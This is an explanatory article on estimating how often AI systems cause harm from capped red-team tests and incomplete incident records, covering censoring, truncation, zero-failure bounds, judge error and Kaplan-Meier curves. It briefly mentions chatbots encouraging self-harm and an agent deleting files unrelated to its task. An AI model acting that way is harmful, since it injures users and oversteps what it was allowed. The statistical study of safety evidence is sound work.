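# Estimating AI harm rates from incomplete incident records and capped red-team testing

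## What is a harm rate, and in what ways can the evidence for it be incomplete?

Artificial intelligence systems sometimes cause harm. A chatbot may encourage a user's suicidal thoughts, or an agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision) may delete files unrelated to its task. It is hard to estimate how often such things happen because the evidence tends to be incomplete. Developers test a system before release, but only until the budget runs out. After release, journalists and researchers keep lists of incidents, but these lists omit incidents that nobody noticed. Many of the tools for working with such evidence come from medicine and insurance, where some patients are still alive when a study ends and small losses are never reported to the insurer.

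A harm rate is the expected number of harmful events per unit of exposure, for a stated system, population and definition of harm. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur". It can be measured in conversations, agent runs or miles driven. An analyst estimates the rate by dividing the number of harmful events that occurred by the total exposure.

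The same failures can give very different rates depending on whether we count responses, conversations or users. Suppose 1,000 people each hold 10 conversations with a chatbot in a month, and each conversation contains 5 responses. Of the 50,000 responses, 20 are harmful, and these occur in 8 conversations held by 4 people. The harm rate is 0.04 percent per response, 0.08 percent per conversation and 0.4 percent per user. The per-user rate also depends on the length of the observation period. Over a year of steady use it would probably rise, while the per-response rate would stay about the same.

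OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives a real example of the same gap. It estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in about 0.07 percent of users active in a given week and about 0.01 percent of messages. These rates measure distress among users, not failures by the model, but the first is about seven times the second, so a reader who saw only one would get a very different impression from a reader who saw only the other.

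Without a denominator, a count can suggest that a harm rate is rising when it is falling. Mengesha's group estimated that people in the United States had about 4 million conversations with chatbots in 2024 in which they sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and about 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged the harm or failed to discourage it in about 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of the 2025 conversations. The count rose by two thirds, while the rate fell from 60 percent to 33 percent.

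The rate also depends on how harm is defined. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that the scoring rule defines the event being counted. If the judge (the person or model that decides whether an output counts as harmful) also flags borderline answers, the measured rate will be higher for the same system.

### Capped tests and incident records

Evidence about harm rates comes mostly from two sources. One is red-team testing, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system behave harmfully, to find its failures before others do. Testers know how many attempts they made, which is the denominator of the harm rate. They also know how many attempts produced harm and at which attempt each line of attack first succeeded, if it did. A test ends when it reaches its budget cap, a limit on attempts, hours or money, whether or not it has found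 a failure. The larger the cap, the stronger the evidence from a test that finds no failures.

Testers do not see ordinary use. OpenAI chooses test conversations that are likely to draw bad responses, and warns that error rates on them do not represent average traffic. On one such set of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, its automated graders found the updated GPT-5 model compliant 92 percent of the time. The remaining 8 percent is a rate per difficult test conversation, not per conversation in general. The 60 percent figure from Mengesha and colleagues has the same weakness. They derived the share of bad responses from OpenAI's results on challenging conversations and applied it to everyday ones, so the level is probably much too high, even if the direction of change is right.

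Incident records describe events from real use, but they don't include a denominator, such as the total number of uses, from which to calculate a rate. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, the two public collections that Mengesha's group used, both aggregate news reports. They lean towards acute, dramatic events reported in English, and a single entry may represent one injured person or hundreds of cases. A harmful event can be lost at several stages between happening and being listed, so the true number of events is at least the number listed, and possibly much higher.

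### From a rate to a count

Two simple models connect an unknown rate to the counts that people observe. The binomial model suits a test. Each of n trials has the same chance p of producing harm, and the result of one trial has no bearing on the next. The probability of exactly k harmful results is then

P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where the bracket counts the ways in which k failures can fall among n trials.

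The Poisson model suits a stream of events over time or use, where there are no separate trials to point to. Events arrive independently at a rate λ per unit of exposure, and over a total exposure E the probability of exactly k events is

P(k) = (λE)^k × e^(−λE) / k!

Luo, Shevchenko and Donnelly (2007), in *Addressing the Impact of Data Truncation and Parameter Uncertainty on Operational Risk*, use the Poisson model for the number of losses a bank suffers in a year from causes such as fraud and error. When harm is rare, the Poisson and binomial models give nearly the same probabilities. With 1,000 conversations and a 0.002 chance of harm in each, the expected number of harmful conversations is 2, and both models give a probability of 27.1 percent for exactly 2.

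Trials in AI tests may not be independent, so a count means little until the tester states what counts as one independent test, the trial unit. By Kaur's accounting, an expert who sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the reply to the one before, has run one trial. Kaur's other example comes from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an older chatbot. The card reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal, or 1.2 percent of prompts. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses, which users would care about because they receive individual responses. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24 percent (4 of 1,640) to 1.2 percent (20 of 1,640).

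### Survival and hazard

Sometimes the better question is how long a system lasts before its first failure. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, count the responses that a language model generates to a given prompt up to and including the first unsafe one. Call that number T. The survival function is the probability that no failure has occurred after t attempts:

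S(t) = P(T > t)

The hazard is the probability that failure happens at attempt t, given that it has not happened yet:

h(t) = P(T = t | T > t − 1)

To survive t attempts, a system must survive each one, so S(t) is the product of (1 − h) over attempts 1 to t. If responses are independent and each has the same probability p of being unsafe, the hazard is always p and S(t) = (1 − p)^t. In continuous time, the hazard is f(t)/S(t), where f is the probability density of the failure time. The density f(t) is roughly the probability of failing in a short interval around t, divided by the interval's length. If the hazard is constant, the failure time follows an exponential distribution.

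Assuming a constant hazard is sometimes a mistake. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) ran 84,540 episodes in which an AI agent could, at each of 20 steps, either wait for a larger reward or take a smaller one and end the episode. Taking the smaller reward counted as a failure, which is hardly a harm but can be analyzed with the same statistics. The initial failure rate was 6.2 percent. If that was the hazard at the first step and it never changed, only 28 percent of episodes would have lasted all 20 steps, but 82 percent did. After the first step, the hazard must have averaged about 0.7 percent per step.

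### Censoring and truncation

Suppose a team launches ten test runs, each capped at 100 attempts. Five runs produce a harmful output before the cap, and five reach attempt 100 without one. The team knows that those last five runs exist and that each would have needed more than 100 attempts to fail, but not how many more. Statisticians call this right-censoring. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applies the idea to chatbot conversations still correct after eight turns, and *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) applies it to dialogues still safe after ten. When a model rarely fails, censored cases can make up nearly the whole data set. Davidov and colleagues use the illustration of a one-in-a-million chance of an unsafe response and ten responses per prompt. With those figures, a tester would expect one failure in about 100,000 prompts.

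If a bank records only losses above 10,000 dollars and keeps no count of smaller ones, an analyst cannot tell whether there were ten smaller losses or ten thousand. This is called truncation, and it is common in banking. Luo and colleagues report that most banks in a 2002 data collection exercise used a cut-off at or below 10,000 euros. *Likelihood construction*, Breheny's university lecture on survival data, gives a medical example, in which a study of people exposed to radiation at Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 could enrol nobody until 1950. Those who died in between are missing, and the researchers have "no direct evidence that they exist at all". Lists of AI incidents have a similar problem with harms too minor or too private to reach a newspaper.

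Both kinds of gap have a standard treatment, which works through the likelihood: the probability of the observed data, viewed as a function of the unknown rate. Each case contributes one factor, and the preferred estimate is the rate that makes the product of the factors largest. A run that failed at attempt t contributes the probability of failing exactly then. A run that reached its cap c contributes the probability of surviving past the cap:

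censored case: S(c)

If the chance of failure p is constant, each of the five unbroken runs contributes a factor of (1 − p)^100 to the likelihood. This factor is valid only if the testers set the cap without regard to how the run was going. If someone cuts a run short because it looks about to fail, the estimate is no longer valid.

A loss of size x, in a record with threshold u, contributes its density divided by the probability of being recorded:

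truncated case: f(x) / P(X > u)

Dividing by a number below one makes up for the missing cases by increasing the contribution of each recorded case. Breheny explains that every case in the sample implies some number of others that could not enter it.

### Which way the errors run

Breheny works through both problems with the same five failure times: 0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 1.6 and 2.7. If the hazard is constant, the best estimate of the failure rate is the number of failures divided by the total time at risk. We can therefore calculate from his data how much error each mistake adds to the estimate.

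| What the analyst has, and does | Failures | Time counted | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five times | 5 | 5.4 | 0.93 |
| Study stops at time 1; survivors contribute their time up to the cap | 3 | 3.1 | 0.97 |
| Study stops at time 1; survivors dropped | 3 | 1.1 | 2.73 |
| Failures before time 1 never recorded; corrected for truncation | 2 | 2.3 | 0.87 |
| Failures before time 1 never recorded; gap ignored | 2 | 4.3 | 0.47 |

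Dropping the censored runs nearly triples the estimated rate, because the runs that reach the cap are the ones that last longest. The opposite mistake, probably the more tempting one in AI safety, is to count those runs as safe. Two of the five would then seem never to fail, when they actually fail at 1.6 and 2.7, and the risk estimate would be too low.

Ignoring the truncation here halves the rate. The two remaining cases could not have entered the record by failing before time 1, yet the naive calculation credits each of them with that first unit of time as though it had been at risk and come through. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, a tutorial on medical registries, calls the result an immortality bias. (Five data points are very few, and the corrected estimates would not usually land this close to the full-data figure. A correction removes the bias, but it cannot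 bring back the lost information.)

A threshold on severity likewise makes harm look rarer than it is. If a bank lists 30 losses in a year and 40 percent of all its losses fall below the threshold, 50 losses occurred. The 40 percent has to come from a source other than the list. The threshold's effect on the estimated size of a loss depends on the curve that the analyst fits. The textbook chapter *Survival Analysis* claims that truncation can't be detected from the data themselves, only from knowledge of how they were collected. This seems slightly too strong for a bank, since most people would be suspicious if the recorded losses started at exactly 10,000 dollars. The claim fits AI incidents better, because news coverage declines gradually as harms get smaller, which leaves records that look the same as if small harms were rare.

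## What does a capped test that finds no harm show?

Suppose testers run 520 independent trials on a chatbot, reach their budget cap and see no harmful output. The observed harm rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher, since a chatbot that produces harmful output once in 1,000 trials on average will often produce none in 520. A test with no harmful results can show that a system's harm rate is probably below some limit, but not that the system is harmless.

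### The highest rate that fits a clean test

If every trial has the same chance p of producing harm, the probability that all n trials are clean is (1 − p)^n. This probability shrinks as p grows, so above some value of p a clean test would be too much of a coincidence. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This value of p is the 95 percent upper bound on the harm rate. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than 5 percent of such tests would find no harm. For 520 trials the bound is 0.57 percent, or about 1 in 174. For 2,100 trials it is 0.14 percent, or about 1 in 701.

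When p is small, the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It gives 0.58 percent for 520 trials, which is close to the exact bound. For 20 trials it gives 15 percent, while the exact bound is 13.9 percent.

The 95 percent describes how reliable the method is. Someone who computed such bounds for many systems would set them too low at most 5 percent of the time. This does not mean that this chatbot has a 95 percent chance of a harm rate below 0.57 percent, because that probability also depends on how likely the various rates were before the test.

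The zero-event bound is a special case of the Clopper-Pearson interval, which works for any number of harmful results. The interval's upper limit is the rate above which a count as low as the observed one would be improbable, and its lower limit is the rate below which a count as high would be improbable. For the 4 flagged prompts out of 328 in the Claude 2 model card, Kaur gives a two-sided 95 percent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent, which allows a 2.5 percent chance of error at each end. Under the same convention, the upper bound for a test with no harmful results is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or 0.71 percent for 520 trials, so a report should state whether its bound is one-sided or two-sided.

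In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) apply the two-sided version to many responses to one fixed prompt. They saw no harmful responses at a lower temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words) and four at a higher one. A bound calculated this way covers only one prompt at one temperature, just as a bound from a benchmark covers only prompts like those in it.

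### How often a harmful system passes

We can also run the calculation in the other direction, starting from a true harm rate and asking how often a test would miss it. Kaur calls this the probability of false certification. It is simply (1 − p)^n, and Kaur tabulates it for a range of rates and test sizes:

| True harm rate | 250 trials | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
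|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

At a true rate of 1 in 1,000, then, 520 trials come back clean 59 percent of the time. To bring that below 5 percent, testers need

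n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995 trials

and they need 4,603 to bring it below 1 percent. If the true rate is 1 in 100, 299 trials are enough for the 5 percent standard. Roughly speaking, a harm that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many trials to rule out.

The 59 percent is the chance that a system with this particular harm rate would pass, not the chance that a system that passed is harmful. If nearly all the systems tested were much safer than this one, most of those that passed would be safe too.

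### Kaur's boundary

Kaur's preprint of July 2026 offers a formula for how much a test that finds no harm should change someone's mind. Kaur, the sole author, works at the research arm of APIsec, a security company, and describes the mathematics as elementary, a special case of a result that Hanley and Lippman-Hand published in 1983. Kaur assumes the harm rates and defends them as reasonable but not authoritative. The verdicts on particular benchmarks depend on these assumptions, but the formulas do not.

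Kaur compares two hypotheses. Under one, the system has an elevated harm rate p_u. Under the other, it has an acceptable rate p_s, which is a fraction r of the elevated one. In most of Kaur's examples r is one half, because safety reports often claim to have halved a harm rate. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the probability of that result under the elevated rate divided by its probability under the acceptable rate:

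Λ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

The updated odds that the rate is elevated are the prior odds multiplied by Λ. A ratio of 1 means that the test was uninformative, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence for the acceptable rate. With 520 trials, an elevated rate of 1 percent and an acceptable rate of 0.5 percent, Λ is 0.07, so someone who began at even odds would now give the elevated rate a 7 percent chance. With rates of 0.1 and 0.05 percent, Λ is 0.77, and the same person would move only from 50 percent to 44 percent, because few failures would be expected at either rate.

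Suppose we want a clean result to bring Λ down to some threshold τ. For rare harms, the number of trials required is about

n ≈ −ln τ / [p_u × (1 − r)]

If nobody can afford more than N trials, we can solve for the rate instead:

p_min ≈ −ln τ / [N × (1 − r)]

If a harm's rate is below p_min, no capped test of this kind can meet the threshold by finding no harm. For a cap of 100,000 trials and a threshold that only requires the result to halve the odds, p_min is about 1 in 72,000. Kaur argues that developers should stop building larger benchmarks for any catastrophic harm rarer than this and look for another kind of evidence. Kaur does not claim that any specific catastrophic harm is that rare, since the rates are contested and mostly unmeasured.

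One way to set the threshold is to weigh how bad each kind of error would be. Kaur sets τ = 1 / (L × O), where O is the prior odds of the elevated rate and L is how many times worse it is to release an unsafe system than to delay a safe one. If L is 100 and the prior odds are even, τ is 0.01. Meeting that threshold takes 915 clean trials for an elevated rate of 1 percent, 9,204 for 0.1 percent and 92,097 for 0.01 percent.

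These numbers depend heavily on which failure rate counts as acceptable. Kaur compares a rate of 1 in 1,000 with a rate of 1 in 2,000, and it takes 4,602 clean trials to shift the odds tenfold. If the alternative were a system that never fails, 2,302 would be enough, because the two systems would be easier to tell apart.

#### Can a clean result outweigh a failure?

Kaur claims that a clean test is sometimes stronger evidence than a test with one failure. Kaur measures strength in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. For 520 trials and an elevated rate of 1 percent, a clean result provides 3.8 bits and a single failure provides 2.8. At an elevated rate of 0.1 percent, the failure is stronger evidence, at 0.6 bits compared with 0.4 for the clean result. The two are equal at a rate of about 0.13 percent, and this crossing point is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of trials.

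The arithmetic is right, but the 1 percent example is less striking than it sounds. A system with a 1 percent harm rate should fail about 5 times in 520 trials, and one with half that rate 2 to 3 times. A single failure is fewer than expected at either rate, so it is also evidence for the lower one. Kaur notes that a single failure favors the lower rate only above twice the crossing rate, or about 0.27 percent here, but the abstract leaves this out. A clean result outweighs a failure that counts against the system only between 0.13 and 0.27 percent.

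A capped test that finds no harm also gives little evidence about whether the system is capable of the harm at all, because when harm is rare, both capable and incapable systems are likely to pass. A single failure that testers can reproduce is nearly conclusive evidence that the system is capable of it.

#### The eight benchmarks

Kaur then applies the formulas to eight evaluation suites. The calculation uses only the number of prompts in each suite, so it doesn't measure how good the prompts are. The smallest suite, XSTest, has 250 prompts, and the largest, a subset of SafetyBench, has 2,100. Seven of the eight are large enough to keep the chance of false certification below 5 percent when the harm rate is 1 percent, but none is large enough when the rate is 0.1 percent.

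Comparing two models is harder than bounding the harm rate of one. Testers need about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between a 1 percent failure rate and a 0.5 percent failure rate. With the existing suites, that chance ranges from 14.9 percent for XSTest to 59.3 percent for SafetyBench. It is 22.6 percent for AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 prompts.

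XSTest and SafetyBench differ from the other six tests. The 250 XSTest prompts are safe requests that check whether a model refuses too often, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. Kaur includes them because people cite all eight to support the same kind of claim about deployment. The audit is best read as a guide to what a test of a given size could establish if its prompts were suitable and its trials independent.

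### What counts as one trial

Independence is a strong assumption, and red-team testing often violates it. Kaur, for example, counts the expert's hundred successive probes as a single trial. If all hundred fail to produce harm, the formula with n = 100 puts the harm rate per probe below 3 percent. But the probes share one person's ideas and one line of attack, so if the basic idea was wrong, the later probes were unlikely to succeed. With n = 1, the upper bound is 95 percent and applies to the chance that a whole campaign succeeds. To get a second trial, the testers have to start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over.

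A hundred clean probes can be stronger evidence of safety than a single clean prompt, but the extra strength comes from the skill of the campaign rather than the number of probes. Suppose a campaign breaks 90 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a system, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match that result at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If the campaign also breaks 85 percent of acceptable systems, its failure divides the odds by only 1.5. These percentages are invented for illustration. To measure how often a campaign breaks unsafe systems, testers would have to run it on a reference model that they know to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report such a result.

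The choice of unit can change the bound even when nobody adapts anything. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) checked an AI evaluation protocol for false positives and found none in 20 components, which gives an upper bound of 13.9 percent on the false-positive rate. Counting each component separately under each operating regime gave none in 54 and a bound of 5.4 percent. The paper based its verdict on the 20 components and treated the finer count as descriptive. That seems right, because retesting a component under another regime is not the same as testing a new one.

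Between full independence and a single trial there is a middle case, in which results are somewhat alike within groups. Benchmark authors often write a few dozen templates and produce many variants of each. If a model handles one variant safely, it will probably handle the others safely as well. Survey statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of trials in a group, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always identical). The effective sample size is the number of trials divided by the design effect. Suppose 520 prompts come from 52 templates with 10 variants each, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1.9, so the prompts give about as much information as 274 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.57 percent to about 1.1 percent.

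Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into the formula for a clean test gives only a rough guide, and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the harm rate vary from template to template. For these 520 prompts, the model gives an upper bound of about 0.82 percent. Using the effective sample size therefore made the bound too high here, though ignoring the templates still made it too low.

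Correlations in real AI tests can be much higher than 0.1. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention by name, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation within a prompt was 0.258 and the design effect was 5.90, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to about 407 independent ones. More answers to the same prompts would have added little, because the answers to one prompt can't be equivalent to more than 1/ρ independent answers, or about 4 here. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance questions, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule and a correlation of about 0.9. All its questions together are equivalent to roughly 130 independent ones.

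Neither of these measured harm. A safety test that finds no failures also can't be used to estimate ρ, because its results don't vary. The testers have to use a value from another test in which failures did occur, or show how the bound changes across a range of plausible values.

The trial unit matters again when the harm takes several steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests that split a dangerous task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state at each one. In its example, the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones. If every failure after release sends the agent back to the beginning, these results support, at 97.5 percent confidence, a limit of 169 attempts before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1 percent. If the agent keeps each milestone it has passed, the limit is only 10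 attempts. The test cannot check the assumption behind both limits, that the agent's chance of passing a milestone is never higher after release than it was in the test, whatever has happened before.

### When the judge is wrong

So far, a "harmful result" has meant one that really was harmful. In practice, the judge, which is often another language model, can miss harmful outputs and flag safe ones. Its sensitivity s is the share of harmful outputs it flags, and its specificity c is the share of safe outputs it passes.

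A clean result is weaker evidence if the judge misses some harmful outputs. If the judge flags only a fraction s of them, the test bounds the rate of flagged harm, and we have to divide that bound by s to get a bound on all harm. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that its automated judges missed 16.4 percent of harmful responses to prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. With that miss rate, the bound for 520 clean trials would rise from 0.57 to 0.69 percent. If the judge caught only one harmful output in five, the bound would be 2.9 percent.

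A test that finds no failures can miss many. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, examined an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. The agent's automated quality gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, so the rule of three would put the failure rate below 3 percent. Human reviewers of the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule, and it did not use the quality scores from a language model judge. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge reported a suspected bug in 125, and the gate passed every one. Most of the defects were service failures, such as mishandled orders, but a safety test that determined failures the same way would be just as misleading.

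When real harm is rare, false alarms can far outnumber the real cases. If 10 of 10,000 responses are harmful, a judge that catches all 10 but also flags 1 percent of the safe ones will flag about 110, making the apparent harm rate about 11 times the true one. Even if a system were perfectly safe, this judge would have only about a 0.5 percent chance of flagging none of 520 responses. A large test that reports no harm therefore suggests that the judge hardly ever flags anything, or that people checked its flags and dismissed them.

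*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared safety judges' verdicts with 6,442 human-verified labels and found that false alarms often inflate the reported success rates of attacks. Asking the same judge repeatedly does little to fix this. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found on one benchmark that ten ratings of an item by the same model gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes.

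If we know how often the judge errs, we can try to correct for it. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The flagged rate q is made up of harmful outputs that the judge catches and safe outputs that it flags by mistake:

q = s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p)

Solving for the true rate p gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists devised in 1978 for imperfect screening tests:

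p = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

For a numerical case we can take the judge in *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio models refuse harmful requests. Human annotators labelled 500 responses. Of the 186 that they considered harmful, the judge caught 183, so s is 0.984. Of the 314 that they considered safe, it flagged 43, so c is 0.863. Now suppose the same judge flags 20 percent of the responses in a new test. The corrected harm rate is

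p = (0.20 + 0.863 − 1) / (0.984 + 0.863 − 1) ≈ 7.4 percent

Nearly two thirds of the flags would be false alarms. The corrected harm rate is also rather uncertain, because the judge's false-alarm rate is estimated from only 314 safe responses. The true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 18 percent, which would put the corrected harm rate anywhere from about 11 percent down to 2.5 percent.

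The correction has failed in practice. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when s + c − 1 is small, which means the judge does little better than guess. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one data set was based on three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. Zhang and colleagues point out that when the judge flags nothing, the formula gives zero or less whatever the true rate is. It therefore cannot correct a clean result from a judge that misses everything.

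The MLCommons benchmark has a different problem, which is that the error rates measured for its judges cannot apply to the benchmark as a whole. Maple and colleagues report that the judges wrongly flagged 37.9 percent of safe responses in a set that humans had labelled. In the benchmark itself, the judges flagged only 11.08 percent of responses to plain prompts and 18.65 percent of responses to attacks. If the false-alarm rate had been the same there, the judges would have flagged more than that even if every response were safe, and the corrected harm rates would be about −59 and −42 percent, which is impossible. Perhaps the labelled set had fewer plain refusals, which are easy to judge. Maple and colleagues advise against treating the absolute rates as precise, and they think the errors may vary between systems and attacks.

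### What a prior adds

A confidence bound uses only the results of the test. A Bayesian analysis also uses a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the analyst believed about the harm rate before the test. The analyst can then give the probability that the rate is below some value, but that probability depends on the prior, and can depend on it heavily when the test finds no harm.

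The simplest prior treats every harm rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. After n trials with no harm, the average of the updated distribution is 1/(n + 2), or 0.19 percent for 520 trials. There is a 95 percent probability that the rate is below 0.57 percent, almost the same as the confidence bound. Another common default, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100 percent. It gives an average of 0.10 percent and a 95 percent upper limit of 0.37 percent.

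An analyst may have results from a similar earlier model to use instead of a default prior. Suppose the earlier model produced 5 harmful results in 1,000 trials, and the analyst counts those trials as if they were the new model's. After 520 trials of the new model with no harmful results, the estimate is 5 in 1,520, or 0.33 percent. This is higher than the estimate from either default prior, and probably more sensible if the two models are alike. If the developers changed a lot between the models, the old record should count for less, but no formula determines how much less.

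Priors matter most when someone wants to conclude that the harm cannot happen at all. Suppose two analysts both start with a 50 percent belief that a system is incapable of some harm. One spreads the other 50 percent evenly over all rates from 0 to 100 percent. After 520 clean trials, this analyst is 99.8 percent sure that the system is incapable, mainly because the prior put most of its weight on high rates, which the test has ruled out. The other analyst spreads the remaining 50 percent evenly over orders of magnitude, so that a rate between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 is as likely as one between 10 and 100 percent. The same 520 trials leave this analyst only 66 percent sure, since a clean test was likely at most of the lower rates.

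## How should test runs that stopped at the budget limit be counted?

Suppose testers try to make an AI agent misbehave in ten scenarios, each with its own harmful task, and stop testing a scenario as soon as the agent produces the harmful result. The agent does so in five scenarios, at attempts 1, 2, 2, 5 and 8. Three other scenarios reach the cap of 10 attempts without a harmful result. The testers have to abandon the last two after 4 and 6 attempts, also without a harmful result, because they lose access to their computers. All five runs without a harmful result are right-censored. The testers want to know how likely the agent is to produce the harmful result in a scenario within ten attempts.

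A tester who drops the runs that ended without a failure has 5 failures in 18 attempts, or 28 percent per attempt. At that rate, 96 percent of scenarios would fail within ten attempts, which is hard to reconcile with the three that lasted all ten. Including the 40 attempts from the dropped runs gives the constant-hazard estimate of 5 failures in 58 attempts, or 8.6 percent per attempt. At that rate, 59 percent of scenarios would fail within ten attempts.

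The constant-hazard assumption fits the early attempts less well. It predicts that about 16 percent of scenarios will fail within two attempts, but three of the ten did. Chance could easily explain the difference in such a small sample, though a method that doesn't need the assumption would be better.

The raw fraction, 5 of 10, needs no assumption about the hazard, but it treats the two abandoned runs as though they would have survived to attempt 10, which is unknown.

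### The Kaplan-Meier curve

The Kaplan-Meier estimator, which two statisticians published in 1958, builds the survival function one failure at a time. At each attempt k where something fails, we count the failures d and the scenarios n that were still under test. The estimated chance of getting through that attempt is 1 − d/n, and we multiply these chances together:

S(t) = product of (1 − d_k / n_k) over all attempts k up to t

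| Attempt | Still under test | Failures | Chance of surviving this attempt | Survival so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 7/9 | 70% |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 58.3% |
| 8 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 43.75% |

After attempt 2, seven scenarios remain. One leaves the test after attempt 4, so six reach attempt 5, where one fails. Another leaves after attempt 6, so four reach attempt 8, where one fails. The estimated chance of getting through attempt 10 without a failure is 43.75 percent, so the estimated chance of failure by then is about 56 percent.

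The extra 6 points come entirely from the two abandoned runs. The method in effect counts the run that ended after attempt 4 as 0.375 of a failure, because that is the estimated chance that a scenario unbroken after 4 attempts fails by attempt 10. For the same reason, it counts the run that ended after attempt 6 as 0.25 of a failure. Adding the five actual failures gives 5.625 out of 10.

These fractions are right only if the abandoned runs would have gone on like the others. That is probably true of runs stopped by a computer outage. It may not be true of runs stopped by a spending limit, because an agent that resists for longer may also use more of the budget per attempt, and then the runs that stop early would be the ones with the more resistant agents. The share of scenarios that failed would have been 50 percent if neither abandoned run had gone on to fail and 70 percent if both had.

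With ten scenarios, though, chance matters more than censoring. The usual measure of uncertainty for a Kaplan-Meier curve is Greenwood's formula, from 1926:

Var(S) = S² × sum of d_k / [n_k × (n_k − d_k)]

The 95 percent interval for the probability of failure by attempt 10 is 27 to 88 percent, calculated on a transformed scale that keeps its limits between 0 and 100 percent.

If every run has the same cap, none of this machinery changes the answer. Suppose the two abandoned runs had also reached attempt 10 unbroken. The calculation becomes

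9/10 × 7/9 × 6/7 × 5/6 = 5/10

When all runs have the same budget, scenarios leave the test early only by failing, so each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving the raw fraction. The method is useful when budgets are unequal, such as when an outage cuts some runs short or someone pools results from a team that allowed 10 attempts with results from a team that allowed 50.

### Why there is no average time to failure

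The data cannot determine the average number of attempts before the agent fails, because an estimated 44 percent of scenarios last beyond attempt 10 and the average depends on when those fail. If they all failed at attempt 11, the average would be about 7 attempts. If they all failed at attempt 1,000, it would be about 440, and if even one never failed, there would be no finite average. The constant-hazard model gives an average of 58/5, or 11.6 attempts, but only by assuming that the hazard is the same beyond the cap as before it.

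The restricted mean avoids the problem by asking how many of the first ten attempts a scenario lasts on average, counting the one on which it fails. It equals the area under the survival curve up to the cap. Here the curve stands at 100 percent for the first attempt, 90 percent for the second, 70 percent for the next three, 58.3 percent for three more and 43.75 percent for the last two:

1 + 0.9 + (3 × 0.7) + (3 × 0.583) + (2 × 0.4375) = 6.6 attempts

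Averaging the ten stopping points as if they were all failures would give 5.8, and averaging the five failures alone would give 3.6.

Researchers have begun to use this measure in experiments on AI agents. Bogdanov and colleagues report it as the average number of steps that agents waited for the larger reward, up to step 20. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) uses it for simulated agents deciding when to eat a marshmallow. A restricted mean depends on its horizon, so one computed to step 20 isn't comparable with one computed to step 10.

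### Discovery curves in the STING study

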